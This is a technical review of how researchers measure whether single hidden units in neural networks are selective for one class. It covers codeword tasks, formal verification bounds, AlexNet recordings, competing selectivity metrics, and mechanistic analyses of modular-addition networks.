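| Class | Total for its block | Two smallest weights elsewhere | Lowest sum | Two largest weights elsewhere | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
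| 1 | 4 | −1.5 and −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 and −1 | −1.5 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0 and 0 | −2.5 | 1 and 1 | −0.5 |

The lowest sum for class 1 is 1.5, from the codeword 1111 0000 1100. The highest for class 2 is 3, from codewords such as 1100 1111 0000. No threshold has all of class 1 above it and all of class 2 below it, so the unit is not selective for class 1.

A small sample could easily miss this. Of the 28 codewords in each class, only 11 in class 1 have a sum of 3 or less, and only 6 in class 2 reach 3. If a researcher tests five random codewords from each class, the unit has a 27% chance of looking selective. With ten from each class, the chance is still about 3%.

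In this small task, a unit with weights of 1 on the class 1 block and 0 elsewhere is selective, because its sum is 4 for every member of class 1 and at most 2 for any other input. No unit can be selective in the full-sized task, because some rare codewords contain two complete blocks. Sorting will therefore show an overlap for every unit in the 2018 networks, however good it is.

Leaving those ambiguous codewords out makes the test more informative. A unit that adds up the class 1 block then has a sum of 50 for every member of class 1 and at most 49 for any other codeword, so it is selective over the entire remaining domain. The gap is 1 over this domain, but would be about 24 on the 500 codewords. Only about one codeword in 3 × 10^24 from another given class comes that close to the boundary, with exactly 49 of those 50 digits on.

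Reporting only the worst case would therefore make an excellent detector look almost useless. It would make sense to report both the exact extremes from sorting and the rate of exceptions in a large fresh sample for each unit.

### Units in deeper layers

Sorting works because the digits outside the block can vary almost freely in this task. A unit in a second hidden layer adds up the first layer's activations, which can't vary freely because they all depend on the same input.

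A network might have a single input x that is either 0 or 1, one hidden unit with an activation of x, and another with an activation of 1 − x. A unit in the next layer adds the two activations, so its sum is always 1. A calculation that used each activation's lowest and highest values separately would give a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, even though no input can produce either extreme.

This cruder calculation is called interval arithmetic. The range it gives always includes the true range, so it can prove a unit selective if the lowest value in the range for inputs inside the category is above the highest value in the range for inputs outside it. If the two ranges overlap, the calculation doesn't show whether the unit is selective. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) explains that loose bounds on one unit lead to looser bounds in later layers,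 and *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes the results for deep networks as very weak.

Researchers in formal verification, a field unrelated to the "verification data" in the 2018 paper, have developed better methods. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines the field's usual problem as determining whether a network has some property for every input in a given set. In the strongest kind of guarantee described in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), the method either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. Testing a sample can produce a counterexample but can't prove that the property holds for the whole set.

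Many verifiers start by calculating a lower and an upper bound for every unit. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains why this helps with ReLUs. If the lower bound on a ReLU's sum is above zero, the unit passes its sum on unchanged for every input in the set. If the upper bound is zero or less, the unit is always off. The remaining ReLUs are uncertain. A verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with an uncertain ReLU on and one with it off, and calculate tighter bounds for each. Better tools also express the bounds as linear functions of earlier values, so that the x terms cancel when x and 1 − x are added.

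Another approach gives the whole problem to an optimisation program. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the standard translation, which gives each ReLU an extra variable that is 0 when the unit is on and 1 when it is off. The codeword task would fit this format well, with each of the 500 inputs as a variable that must be 0 or 1. For class 1, 50 equations would set the block digits to 1, and one more would make the other 450 digits add up to 150. Those 51 equations describe all 10^123 members of the class. The program could then search for the lowest activation of a deep unit inside the class and the highest outside it.

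A search for an input that gives a hidden unit a particular value might not finish. Sälzer and Lange prove that deciding whether a network can reach a given output is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer and one output unit. A fast method that worked for every such network would also solve a large family of difficult problems that have no known fast method. The output unit in that network is in the same position as a unit in a second hidden layer, so the result applies to the units at issue here.

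Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three terms, at least one of which must be true. For every variable x, two ReLUs calculate how far x is from one half. This distance reaches its maximum of one half only when x is 0 or 1. The output unit adds up these distances and subtracts the activations of other ReLUs, one per clause, that switch on when their clause fails. Its activation can reach n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and no clause fails, so finding its highest activation solves the puzzle.

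NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and real networks can be easier to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 hidden units and five inputs to an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases.

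The size of a network is not very informative without the size of the input set. For the large image classifier, the set consisted of slightly altered versions of particular photographs. The cersyve benchmark required a property to hold throughout a bounded state space, but each state had only two to six numbers. The benchmark closest to the codeword task consists of logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables, whereas the codewords have 500 digits.

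Even checking a network on every small change to a photograph can take too long. In a separate trial on six image networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 5% of them. On the hardest network, it ran out of time on 14%.

Researchers can also shrink the input set before testing. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a grid, both in the test and when the network is in use, so that the network receives only a finite number of inputs. Five input variables with 50 levels each give about 312 million possible inputs, which a computer testing a million per second could finish in just over five minutes, but 500 variables give far too many to test even with two levels each.

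Running the network on every input still has one advantage over a proof, because the recorded values come from the program itself. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof that a unit has a gap of 0.00001 might not hold for the program that people run. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues put borderline counterexamples in a separate category.

### How far the set should extend

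A verifier can test a unit on any precisely defined set of inputs, so researchers still have to choose the set. The best argument for a narrow set is that inputs outside the task have no right answer. For example, a row of 500 zeros belongs to none of the ten classes, so it isn't an error for a unit to activate on it.

In the codeword task, if a researcher tests all 2^500 patterns and counts everything that isn't a class 1 codeword as outside the category, no first-layer sigmoid or ReLU unit can be selective for class 1. The test therefore can't tell good detectors from bad ones. For any such unit, some class 1 codeword gives the lowest weighted sum of inputs. At least one of that codeword's digits outside the block can be switched without lowering the sum. Otherwise, every such digit that is on would have a positive weight and every one that is off would have a negative weight, so exchanging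 an on digit with an off one would give a class 1 codeword with a lower sum. The switched pattern has one too many or too few digits on to be a codeword, yet it activates the unit at least as strongly as a real member of class 1 does.

The fault lies in how this test defines the category. If the category is "the whole class 1 block is on", every pattern has a definite answer, whether or not it is a codeword. A unit with weights of 1 on the block and 0 elsewhere passes over all 2^500 patterns, again by 50 to 49. For a first-layer unit in general, the exact condition is

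smallest weight in the block > combined size of the other 450 weights

where "size" ignores the signs. A trained unit would almost certainly fail this, since the other weights would have to average less than 1/450 of the smallest one in the block. It could still be an excellent detector for the codewords it normally receives.

The case for a wide set is that networks in use meet inputs their designers never listed, and many of these have clear answers. Huang and colleagues describe adversarial examples, in which a change to an image, sometimes too small for people to see, makes a network give the wrong answer. The altered photograph of a tank still shows a tank, even though it was in nobody's dataset, so counting only the listed photographs would leave out errors that matter.

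Which inputs count as all of them should depend on the wording of the claim. If researchers say that a unit marks class 1 in the codeword task, the claim covers 10^124 codewords, and static-like patterns are irrelevant. The 500 codewords are enough only for a claim about those 500. If researchers say that a unit detects tanks, they need photographs of tanks in all weathers, including some that the network was never trained on.

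### What to report with a selectivity score

A reader can judge a score only if the researchers report which inputs they tested, how many there were, how they chose them and what they left out. Some recent work includes the tested inputs in its definitions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which presents a method for finding what a unit in an image network responds to, defines a unit's activation distribution as its set of activations on a named "probe dataset".

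A full statement about the "on" unit that Gale and colleagues use as an example would be roughly as follows. The unit separated one class from the other nine with a score of about 0.12 on the 500 codewords used to train the network. A program drew these codewords at random, 50 for each class, from the about 10^124 that the rules allow. The researchers reported no scores for other codewords.

When researchers in this line of work moved on to photographs, they scored units only on images that the network had classified correctly. Leaving out inputs can raise a unit's score but never lower it, so a report that omits the misclassified images should say how many there were and preferably give the score with them included.

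## 2018 to 2020: from artificial patterns to photographs

At the end of their 2018 paper on codewords, Gale and colleagues asked whether such simple networks could reveal anything about deep ones, which have many hidden layers. They cautiously suggested that local codes might appear in the middle and higher layers of a deep network, but did not expect any in the early layers or in the last layer before the outputs.

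Two results with codewords led the group to this. Local codes disappeared when the members of a class had too little in common, and the early layers of an image network receive raw pixels, which have little in common from one picture of a dog to the next. Local codes also became rare when each class had its own output unit, as it does in nearly all image classifiers. The group expected this effect to be strongest in the layer next to the outputs.

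The prediction went far beyond the evidence. The codeword networks had only one hidden layer, which received the raw input and was also the penultimate layer. Experiments on them could show that a one-hot output suppresses local codes in the adjacent layer, but not how many layers back the effect reaches.

In a follow-up study, the same three researchers gave networks a second hidden layer. These networks lost their local codes under conditions common in image recognition: large training sets, ReLUs, early stopping and softmax. Early stopping means ending training once the network is accurate enough. Softmax is a last step that turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities.

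Most of this fits the 2018 results, where the number of local codes fell with more training examples and rose with longer training. ReLUs are the exception, because they had slightly increased the number of local codes in the networks with one hidden layer. Either a second layer changes their effect, or one of the other conditions was mostly responsible for the result. The follow-up still gave a reason to doubt the prediction, since a typical image network has nearly all these features.

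### Looking for local codes in AlexNet

The group then recorded the activity of the hidden units in AlexNet, a 2012 network whose success is often said to have started the modern era of neural networks (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*). AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of a collection called ImageNet, which include dog breeds, bird species and kinds of household object.

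AlexNet starts with five convolutional layers. A unit in one of these is a filter that looks for the same small pattern at every position in the picture. Two layers of ordinary hidden units follow, named fc6 and fc7, and then a layer called fc8 with one output unit per class. Softmax turns the fc8 values into probabilities. The group recorded from the last three hidden layers:

| Layer | Units in the layer | Units recorded | Share of the layer |
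|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (the last convolutional layer) | 256 | 233 | 91% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 2,738 | 67% |
| fc7 (the penultimate layer) | 4,096 | 2,239 | 55% |

They showed AlexNet all the photographs in the collection, more than 1.2 million, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. With 5,210 hidden units, that makes about 3.8 billion pairings of a unit with a photograph. None of the units was a local code for any class.

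The result for fc7 fits the 2018 prediction, and the results for conv5 and fc6 go against it.

The group did not have time to record every unit, but they chose units at random, so they are very unlikely to have missed a whole population of local codes. If fc7 had contained only four local codes, the sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one.

A negative result holds even though the photographs are only a sample of all possible photographs, because a unit that fails on 721,536 photographs would also fail on any larger set that included them. Leaving out the misclassified photographs, roughly four in ten, could only have helped the units pass, as could using the same collection AlexNet had learned from.

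A selective unit could have failed the test because it covered only the 1,000 labelled classes, not broader categories. A perfect detector of dogs would fail for every breed, because photographs of all the other breeds would count as outside the category. Unit 183 in conv5 might be a dog detector, though probably not a perfect one. People who looked at artificial pictures designed to activate it strongly said "dogs", while the top-ranked labelled class was the flat-coated retriever.

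### Output units that fail the same test

The group also tested AlexNet's output units, which are the most likely to be local codes because training pushes each one to respond to a single class. They reported in one part of the paper that 10% of the probability units passed and in another that none did, so at least 90% failed.

This seems impossible at first, because the group used only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. But a correct classification means that the right output unit was the most active of the 1,000 for that photograph. A selectivity score compares different photographs on the same unit. Suppose that AlexNet is unsure about two pictures:

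| Photograph | Goldfinch unit | Unit for the other bird | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goldfinch, partly hidden | 0.35 | 0.30 | goldfinch, correct |
| Another small bird | 0.40 | 0.55 | the other bird, correct |

Both answers are correct, but the goldfinch unit is more active for the other bird than for the goldfinch. Its selectivity score is at most 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05.

This can't happen if every goldfinch gets a probability above 0.5. When AlexNet correctly classifies a photograph of anything else, the unit for the correct class has a higher value than the goldfinch unit. The two values can't add up to more than 1, so the goldfinch unit must be below 0.5. A few photographs that the network is unsure about, some of the unit's own class and some of a similar one, are enough to stop a probability unit from separating its class from the others.

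The real goldfinch unit came close, with about 95% of the goldfinches activating it more than any photograph of something else did. The average was about 80% for the probability units but only about 5% for the fc8 units, which hold the same information before softmax is applied.

The drop is so large because softmax depends only on the differences between fc8 values. Suppose the goldfinch unit in fc8 has a value of 10 for a goldfinch, and the next highest unit has 5. For another bird, the goldfinch unit has 12, but the correct unit has 18. The goldfinch unit's raw value is higher for the wrong bird, but if we ignore the other 998 units, softmax turns the 10 into a probability of 0.993 and the 12 into 0.002. AlexNet's answer depends on how the fc8 units compare, so the value of just one gives a researcher much less information.

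Every output of the codeword networks had to be above 0.9 or below 0.1, so in the version with one output unit per class, each output unit had a selectivity score of at least 0.8 on the training data. AlexNet's training didn't require such a gap, and most of its output units don't have one, so it's less surprising that its hidden units don't either.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Other researchers had reported plenty of selective units in image networks, including AlexNet. They had used different measures, so Gale and colleagues calculated several of these for the same units. In 2020 the group extended the comparison with measures from signal detection, the theory of telling a signal from noise. Four of the measures work as follows:

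- **Precision** is the share of the photographs that activate the unit most that belong to one class. Bolei Zhou's group introduced it in 2015, using the top 60 photographs and asking people what they showed. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the precision was 50/60, or 0.83. A unit above 0.75 counted as an "object detector". The Bristol group used the class labels instead of human judges.
- **CCMAS**, or class-conditional mean activation selectivity, compares averages. If m is the unit's mean activation for the class and r its mean activation for everything else, CCMAS = (m − r) / (m + r). It is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when the unit is silent outside the class. Ari Morcos's group used it in 2018.
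- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of the class that activates the unit more than every photograph outside the class does. A local code that signals by switching on has a recall of 100%. The 2019 paper calls this top-class selectivity.
- **Maximum informedness** is the measure that Martin used for grouped patterns, the share of the class above the best possible threshold minus the share of all other photographs above it.

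The four can disagree wildly about one unit. Unit 1199 in fc6 had the highest precision in its layer:

| Measure | Unit fc6.1199, for Monarch butterflies |
|---|---|
| Precision over the top 60 | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Recall at perfect precision | under 5% |
| Local code? | no |

By the 2015 criterion this unit is a Monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show Monarchs. But AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, and the other 1,182 rank lower. The unit's most common activation for Monarchs was zero, which occurred 72 times. The group printed some of these photographs, and they clearly show Monarchs.

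The low recall follows from the precision. One of the top 60 photographs does not show a butterfly, so at most 59 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs, or 4.8%, can rank above every photograph without one.

The CCMAS of 0.92 is high because the unit's mean activation was much lower for other photographs than for Monarchs. The mean for Monarchs was 39.2, so by the formula the mean for everything else must have been about 1.6. About 83% of all the photographs produced an activation of exactly zero, which keeps the second mean low even if some of the others activate the unit strongly.

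So the group is right that "Monarch detector" is the wrong name for this unit, but the unit does carry information about Monarchs. An informedness of 0.82 means that some threshold has at least 82% of the Monarchs above it and at most 18% of the other images. A reader who saw only "no local codes" or "recall under 5%" wouldn't guess that the unit separates Monarchs from other images this well.

The same disagreement runs through all three hidden layers. These are averages from the 2019 paper, which used the top 100 photographs for precision:

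| Layer | Recall at perfect precision | Precision | CCMAS | CCMAS for the second-highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The last column is especially strong evidence against CCMAS. If a high score meant that a unit was selective for one class, the same unit shouldn't score nearly as high for another. Unit 0 in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the 100 photographs that activated it most was the orangutan, with 14.

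Gale and colleagues also invented three units to show how CCMAS can mislead, each tested on ten classes of 100 items. The first unit responds to only one of the 1,000 items. Its mean activation outside that item's class is zero, so its CCMAS is a perfect 1, although it does not respond to 99% of the class. The second responds to every member of one class and nothing else, and it also scores 1. The third responds strongly to everything, but its activation is always 0.1 higher for one class. If the activations are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, even though the unit separates the class perfectly.

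### Butterflies are rare

In the 2020 comparison, unit 3290 had the highest informedness, scoring 0.91 for Monarchs, but it also had a seemingly very poor "false alarm rate" of over 99%.

These two numbers can't both be right under the group's own definition, which makes the false alarm rate the share of non-butterflies above the threshold. Informedness subtracts exactly that share:

0.91 = (share of butterflies above) − (false alarm rate)

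The first share can't exceed 1, so the false alarm rate can't exceed 0.09, or 9%.

The group's explanation of the number instead describes the share of photographs above the threshold that do not show Monarchs. This share can be very high even for a good detector when the thing it detects is rare. Here, 720,295 photographs showed other things, about 580 for every Monarch. If all 1,241 Monarchs and 9% of the other photographs were above the threshold, about 64,800 of the unit's selections would be wrong, or 98% of them. An informedness of 0.91 allows no higher share, so "above 99%" is slightly too high even on this reading. The paper's figures don't explain the difference.

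The same unit would look very different in an artificial task because the ratio of nonmembers to class members would be different. The codeword dataset had only nine nonmembers for every member of a class. With the same threshold performance, a unit would select all 50 members and about 40 nonmembers, so about 45% of its selections would be wrong.

Precision over the top 60 has the opposite problem in a small dataset. A codeword class has only 50 members, so even a perfect detector's precision can't exceed 0.83. A unit can fill its top 60 with Monarchs and still miss 95% of the 1,241 available.

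People who design artificial tasks choose these proportions themselves, usually using a few classes of equal size. This makes networks easier to compare, but a measure that depends on the proportions has to be adjusted for them before it can be used on photographs. Informedness doesn't need this adjustment, because each share is calculated within its own group.

### Searching for the picture a unit responds to most

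Nobody can test a unit on every possible photograph, but a computer can search for the ones that activate it most. This method, activation maximisation, starts with an image and repeatedly changes it to raise the unit's activation. The basic search tends to produce noise, so the group used a version that generates its images with a second network trained to produce realistic pictures.

They made 100 images for each of 3,299 units and showed them as panels to 333 people, who had to say whether the images in a panel had an object, animal or place in common:

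| Layer | Units for which at least 80% of people said yes | How often the people's answer matched the unit's top class |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 23% |
| fc8 (output) | 59.3% | 95% |

The method works well for output units, so bad pictures probably don't explain the poor results in the hidden layers. Most hidden units in AlexNet apparently don't respond most strongly to an object that people would recognise. Even when a unit does, that tells us little about its selectivity. Most of the hidden units that people could interpret had a recall at perfect precision well under 1%.

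Unlike recordings of a unit's responses to ImageNet photographs, activation maximisation goes beyond the dataset. But it searches only for inputs that activate the unit strongly, and selectivity also depends on the unit's weakest response to a member of the class. For the Monarch unit, it would probably produce an image of a butterfly and miss the butterfly photographs that give zero activation.

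AlexNet was old by 2020, so the group looked at three units from two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Another method, network dissection, had identified these as the best bus detectors in their networks. It takes the area of a picture where the unit is active and the object is present, divides it by the area where either is true, and labels the unit a "detector" if the result is above 0.04. The three units had precisions of 0, 0.27 and 0.53 for buses, all below the 0.75 that Zhou's group had required. Three units are a very small sample, but if the highest-scoring units aren't bus detectors, lower-scoring units labelled as bus detectors need further checking too.

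### What could explain the difference

A codeword network with 500 hidden units had about 20 local codes, while the group found none among ten times as many units in AlexNet. Gale and colleagues suggest that the superposition catastrophe explains why AlexNet differs from the word networks of 2014 and 2015, since AlexNet, unlike those networks, has to deal with only one item at a time.

But the codeword networks, Berkeley's logic network and the 2017 face networks also received one input at a time, and all of them learned selective units. The 2019 paper mentions reports of selective units in image generators, where the superposition problem doesn't arise, and acknowledges that AlexNet's much greater size might be the real difference.

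Size is one of many differences:

| | Codeword networks, 2018 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used to score units | 500 | 721,536 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Inputs outside a class for each one inside | 9 | about 1,000 on average |
| What class members share | a block of 50 digits | nobody can say exactly |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 7 |
| Hidden units | mostly sigmoids | ReLUs |
| Output for each class | 25 of 50 units on | one unit on, with softmax |

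The difference in the first row could produce a contrast even if the units were equally selective. Suppose that only one in 10,000 inputs from outside a unit's class activates it more than the class member that activates it least. In a test with 450 outside inputs, the unit has a 96% chance of looking perfectly selective. With 720,000, the chance is about 5 in 10^32. Studies may find local codes in small tasks partly because those tasks have fewer inputs on which a unit could fail.

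But this can't be the whole explanation, at least not for the Monarch unit. Its activation was zero for about 5.8% of Monarchs. A sample of only 50 Monarchs, the number of codewords in a class, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Even one rules out a gap, because a ReLU's activation can't go below zero.

The group put its recorded activations online, so someone could easily check how much the number of inputs matters. They could repeatedly choose ten classes and 50 photographs from each, then score the same hidden units on those 500 photographs. If local codes were about as numerous as in 2018, the number of inputs would explain most of the difference between the studies. If they stayed rare, the cause would have to be the network or the photographs.

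Vankov and Bowers found local codes for faces in a small network, so photographs themselves are probably not the cause. However, they used so few photographs that their test was even easier to pass than the codeword test.

The one-hot output is a better candidate. It nearly eliminated local codes in the codeword networks, and all of AlexNet's hidden layers were trained with it. If its effect extends back from fc7 to fc6 and conv5, it would explain all three zeros. The shared features are another candidate. Fifty identical digits in every codeword are an unusually strong clue, and Monarch photographs may have nothing equally simple in common, since some show the butterfly from the side, some from above and some half hidden by a flower.

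These explanations are very hard to separate with photographs. In the codeword task, the group could switch off a tenth of the shared block, leave everything else unchanged and count the local codes again. Nobody can remove a tenth of what Monarchs have in common, because nobody knows everything they have in common. An artificial task gives researchers that control. Its rules are also known, so researchers can ask what a unit would do on inputs that nobody generated.

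The drawback is that the results may hold only for tasks like the artificial one. The 2018 prediction, for example, was reasonable given the evidence but wrong in two of the three layers tested. Finding out what AlexNet's units do required recording them directly.

The AlexNet result holds even though the unit wasn't tested on every possible image, because two photographs are enough to show that a unit isn't a perfect Monarch detector: one of a Monarch that leaves the unit at zero and one of something else that activates it.

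### Whether selective units matter to the network

Selective units would be interesting mainly if networks relied on them. Zhou's group had argued that object detectors play an important part in recognising particular objects. In 2018, Morcos's group removed units from image networks and found that those with a high CCMAS were not especially important to performance. According to Gale and colleagues, the group concluded that studying highly selective units, or the pictures that activate them most, might be a misleading way to understand a network.

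Gale and colleagues think the measure may be at fault. If CCMAS gives a top score to a unit that responds to one photograph in a hundred, it's no surprise that removing high-scoring units does little harm. The objection is fair but unlikely to be the full answer. In the word network of 2015, researchers used the strict selectivity score, which doesn't have this fault, and the highest-scoring units were still no more important than the others.

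In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training itself to discourage units from favouring particular classes. Meta AI (2020) summarised the lesson with the example of "cat neurons", saying that if a network can learn to recognise cats just as well without them, researchers shouldn't focus on them to understand networks. It recommended studying how large groups of units work together.

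Such training gets rid of local codes if it makes a unit's average activation the same for every class, because a unit that is more active for every cat than for anything else must also have a higher average for cats. Reducing the differences isn't enough, because a perfect local code can have a very low score, like the invented unit with a CCMAS of 0.06.

Removing a unit from a trained network shows whether that network depends on it, while training a network without selective units shows that the task can be solved without them. At least one codeword network with 90% dropout also solved its task without selective units. But a network that can do without cat neurons might still use them if it has them. The removal experiments therefore seem more relevant to understanding a particular network, and the training experiments to the claim that good performance requires selective units.

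Researchers have kept using several measures side by side, and many have looked for face-selective units in deep networks with the kinds of measures neuroscientists use on brain recordings. Lado (2025) notes that it is unclear how well these measures agree, how stable they are and how they relate to behaviour, and uses deep networks to compare a wide range of them. The Monarch unit suggests that such comparisons need to take account of how many of the test pictures show faces. Precision depends on this and informedness doesn't, so two studies could rank the same units differently just because one used more faces.

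## 2021 to 2026: arithmetic and logic tasks checked on every input

In the early 2020s, researchers trying to work out the algorithms inside neural networks began to train them on arithmetic, where the right answers are known and the complete list of inputs is short. For example, it is possible to list every pair of non-negative whole numbers below 113, but not every photograph of a butterfly.

The best-known case is modular addition, which works like a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the hand passes zero. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on this task. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and tested the network on the rest, so they knew how it performed on every possible input.

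The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It reads a row of symbols, here two numbers and an equals sign. A part called attention combines information from the three positions and passes it to a layer of hidden units, here 512 ReLUs. If each position could hold any of the 114 symbols, there would be 1,481,544 possible inputs. A computer could run the network on all of those too, though most of them, such as three equals signs in a row, aren't addition problems.

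Nanda and colleagues plotted the activation of hidden unit 0 for every pair of numbers on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The activation rose and fell regularly, repeating 42 times along each side. Most other units were periodic too, with a frequency of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

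### Why a selectivity test finds nothing here

A researcher looking for local codes would probably ask whether any hidden unit responds only when the answer is, say, 10. In the simplest networks for this task, which have no attention, that is impossible. A hidden unit in such a network adds one weight for the first number to one weight for the second. To be selective for the answer 10, it would need a higher sum for 3 + 7 and for 4 + 6 than for 3 + 6 or 4 + 7. But the two right pairs use exactly the same four weights as the two wrong pairs, so they have the same total. Both right pairs can't be ahead of both wrong ones. (A bell-shaped value unit could manage it for the answer 112, which only pairs adding up to exactly 112 produce.)

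Attention can multiply its inputs, so this argument doesn't cover the network that Nanda's group trained. But even if one of that network's units followed a cosine of the total perfectly and peaked at 1 for one answer, the next answer around the circle would still produce cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The unit's selectivity score would be about 0.0015, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold that Gale and colleagues used for codewords.

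The usual tests would therefore find no local codes, and a jitter plot of the unit would show a smear. Arranging the same 12,769 recordings by the two numbers reveals the pattern. The selectivity test would miss it because it doesn't test the right hypothesis, and more inputs would not help.

### How periodic units produce an answer

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Whole turns don't change a position on the circle, so sums start again at zero when they reach 113.

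Networks can't add angles directly, because they work with the sines and cosines. The step from one to the other is a school formula. If w stands for 2πk/113, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar formula gives the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.

With one frequency the runner-up is very close. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, and at frequency 42 the wrong answer 72 scores almost as well. The other frequencies separate them:

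| Frequency | Score of 37 (right) | Score of 72 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | −0.52 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.31 |
| 42 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 52 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Total | 5 | 1.49 |

Unlike this table, the trained network gives the five frequencies unequal weights, but a weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in its output scores.

To check the account, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 well-fitted units with the values from the formulas, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly harmed performance, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced the network's loss, a measure of error, by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions through which the output layer reads the hidden units (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results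 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

This is stronger evidence than that from the 2015 word network, where removing single units had erratic effects. Here the group removed a frequency shared by dozens of units. The weak point is that the group left the remaining 79 units unchanged when it swapped in the formulas, so that test does not show that the formulas alone would be enough.

The complete list of pairs also helped to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new inputs long after it has memorised its training examples. Accuracy on the untrained pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then jumped to nearly 100%. Nanda's group used two measures, one keeping only the five frequencies and the other removing only those, and found that the periodic mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400. The jump came later, while the network was discarding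 what it had memorised. Running every pair at pass 9,000 and recording only the answers would have missed a mechanism that was mostly in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

### Noisy units that vote

Nanda's group did not fully explain how a layer of ReLUs turns separate waves for a and b into a wave for a + b. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this in a smaller network with 512 hidden units and no attention. They trained it on all 529 pairs of 23 numbers, so the training data included every possible input.

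Every hidden unit ended up with one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies possible for 23 numbers. Units with the same frequency differed in phase, meaning the point on the circle where they peak, and these phases were spread almost evenly. Each unit's outgoing weights followed a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase.

The doubled phase is what makes the sum come out. The theory uses units that square their sum instead of ReLUs, which makes the calculation short. A unit with phase φ computes (cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ))² for the numbers x and y, and contributes that amount times cos(wj + 2φ) to the score of answer j. Averaged over all phases, most of the product cancels and three terms remain:

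½ cos(w(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2y − j))

The last two wrongly favour twice the first number and twice the second. For 3 + 8, adding all 11 frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer, 11, a score of 5.25. The wrong answers 6 and 16 get 2.375 each, and the other twenty get −0.5 each. He et al. call the result a "flawed indicator function". It raises the scores of two wrong answers as well as the right one, but the right one always scores highest.

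No single unit's response in this network gives the answer, no matter how many inputs one records. The answer appears only when the errors of many units cancel. *Distributed Representations* described codes of this kind in 1986, but in this network each unit's exact contribution is known mathematically.

It's less clear why training produces waves. He et al. prove that, in their setting, frequencies compete inside each unit and the one with the best starting size and alignment wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier analyses assumed a wave description from the start, and tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

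### Clocks, pizzas and the same recordings

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on 59 numbers, or 3,481 pairs, and concluded that such networks can learn more than one algorithm. With ordinary attention, their network added angles as Nanda's had, a method they called the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it treated both numbers alike, the network used a different method, which they called the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which slice of the disc contains it.

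The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because different pairs share the same midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. In general, the score of the right answer is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for numbers on opposite sides. Using several circles reduces the problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. The Clock network's accuracy with three circles was 100%.

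Zhong's group also found that, for single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

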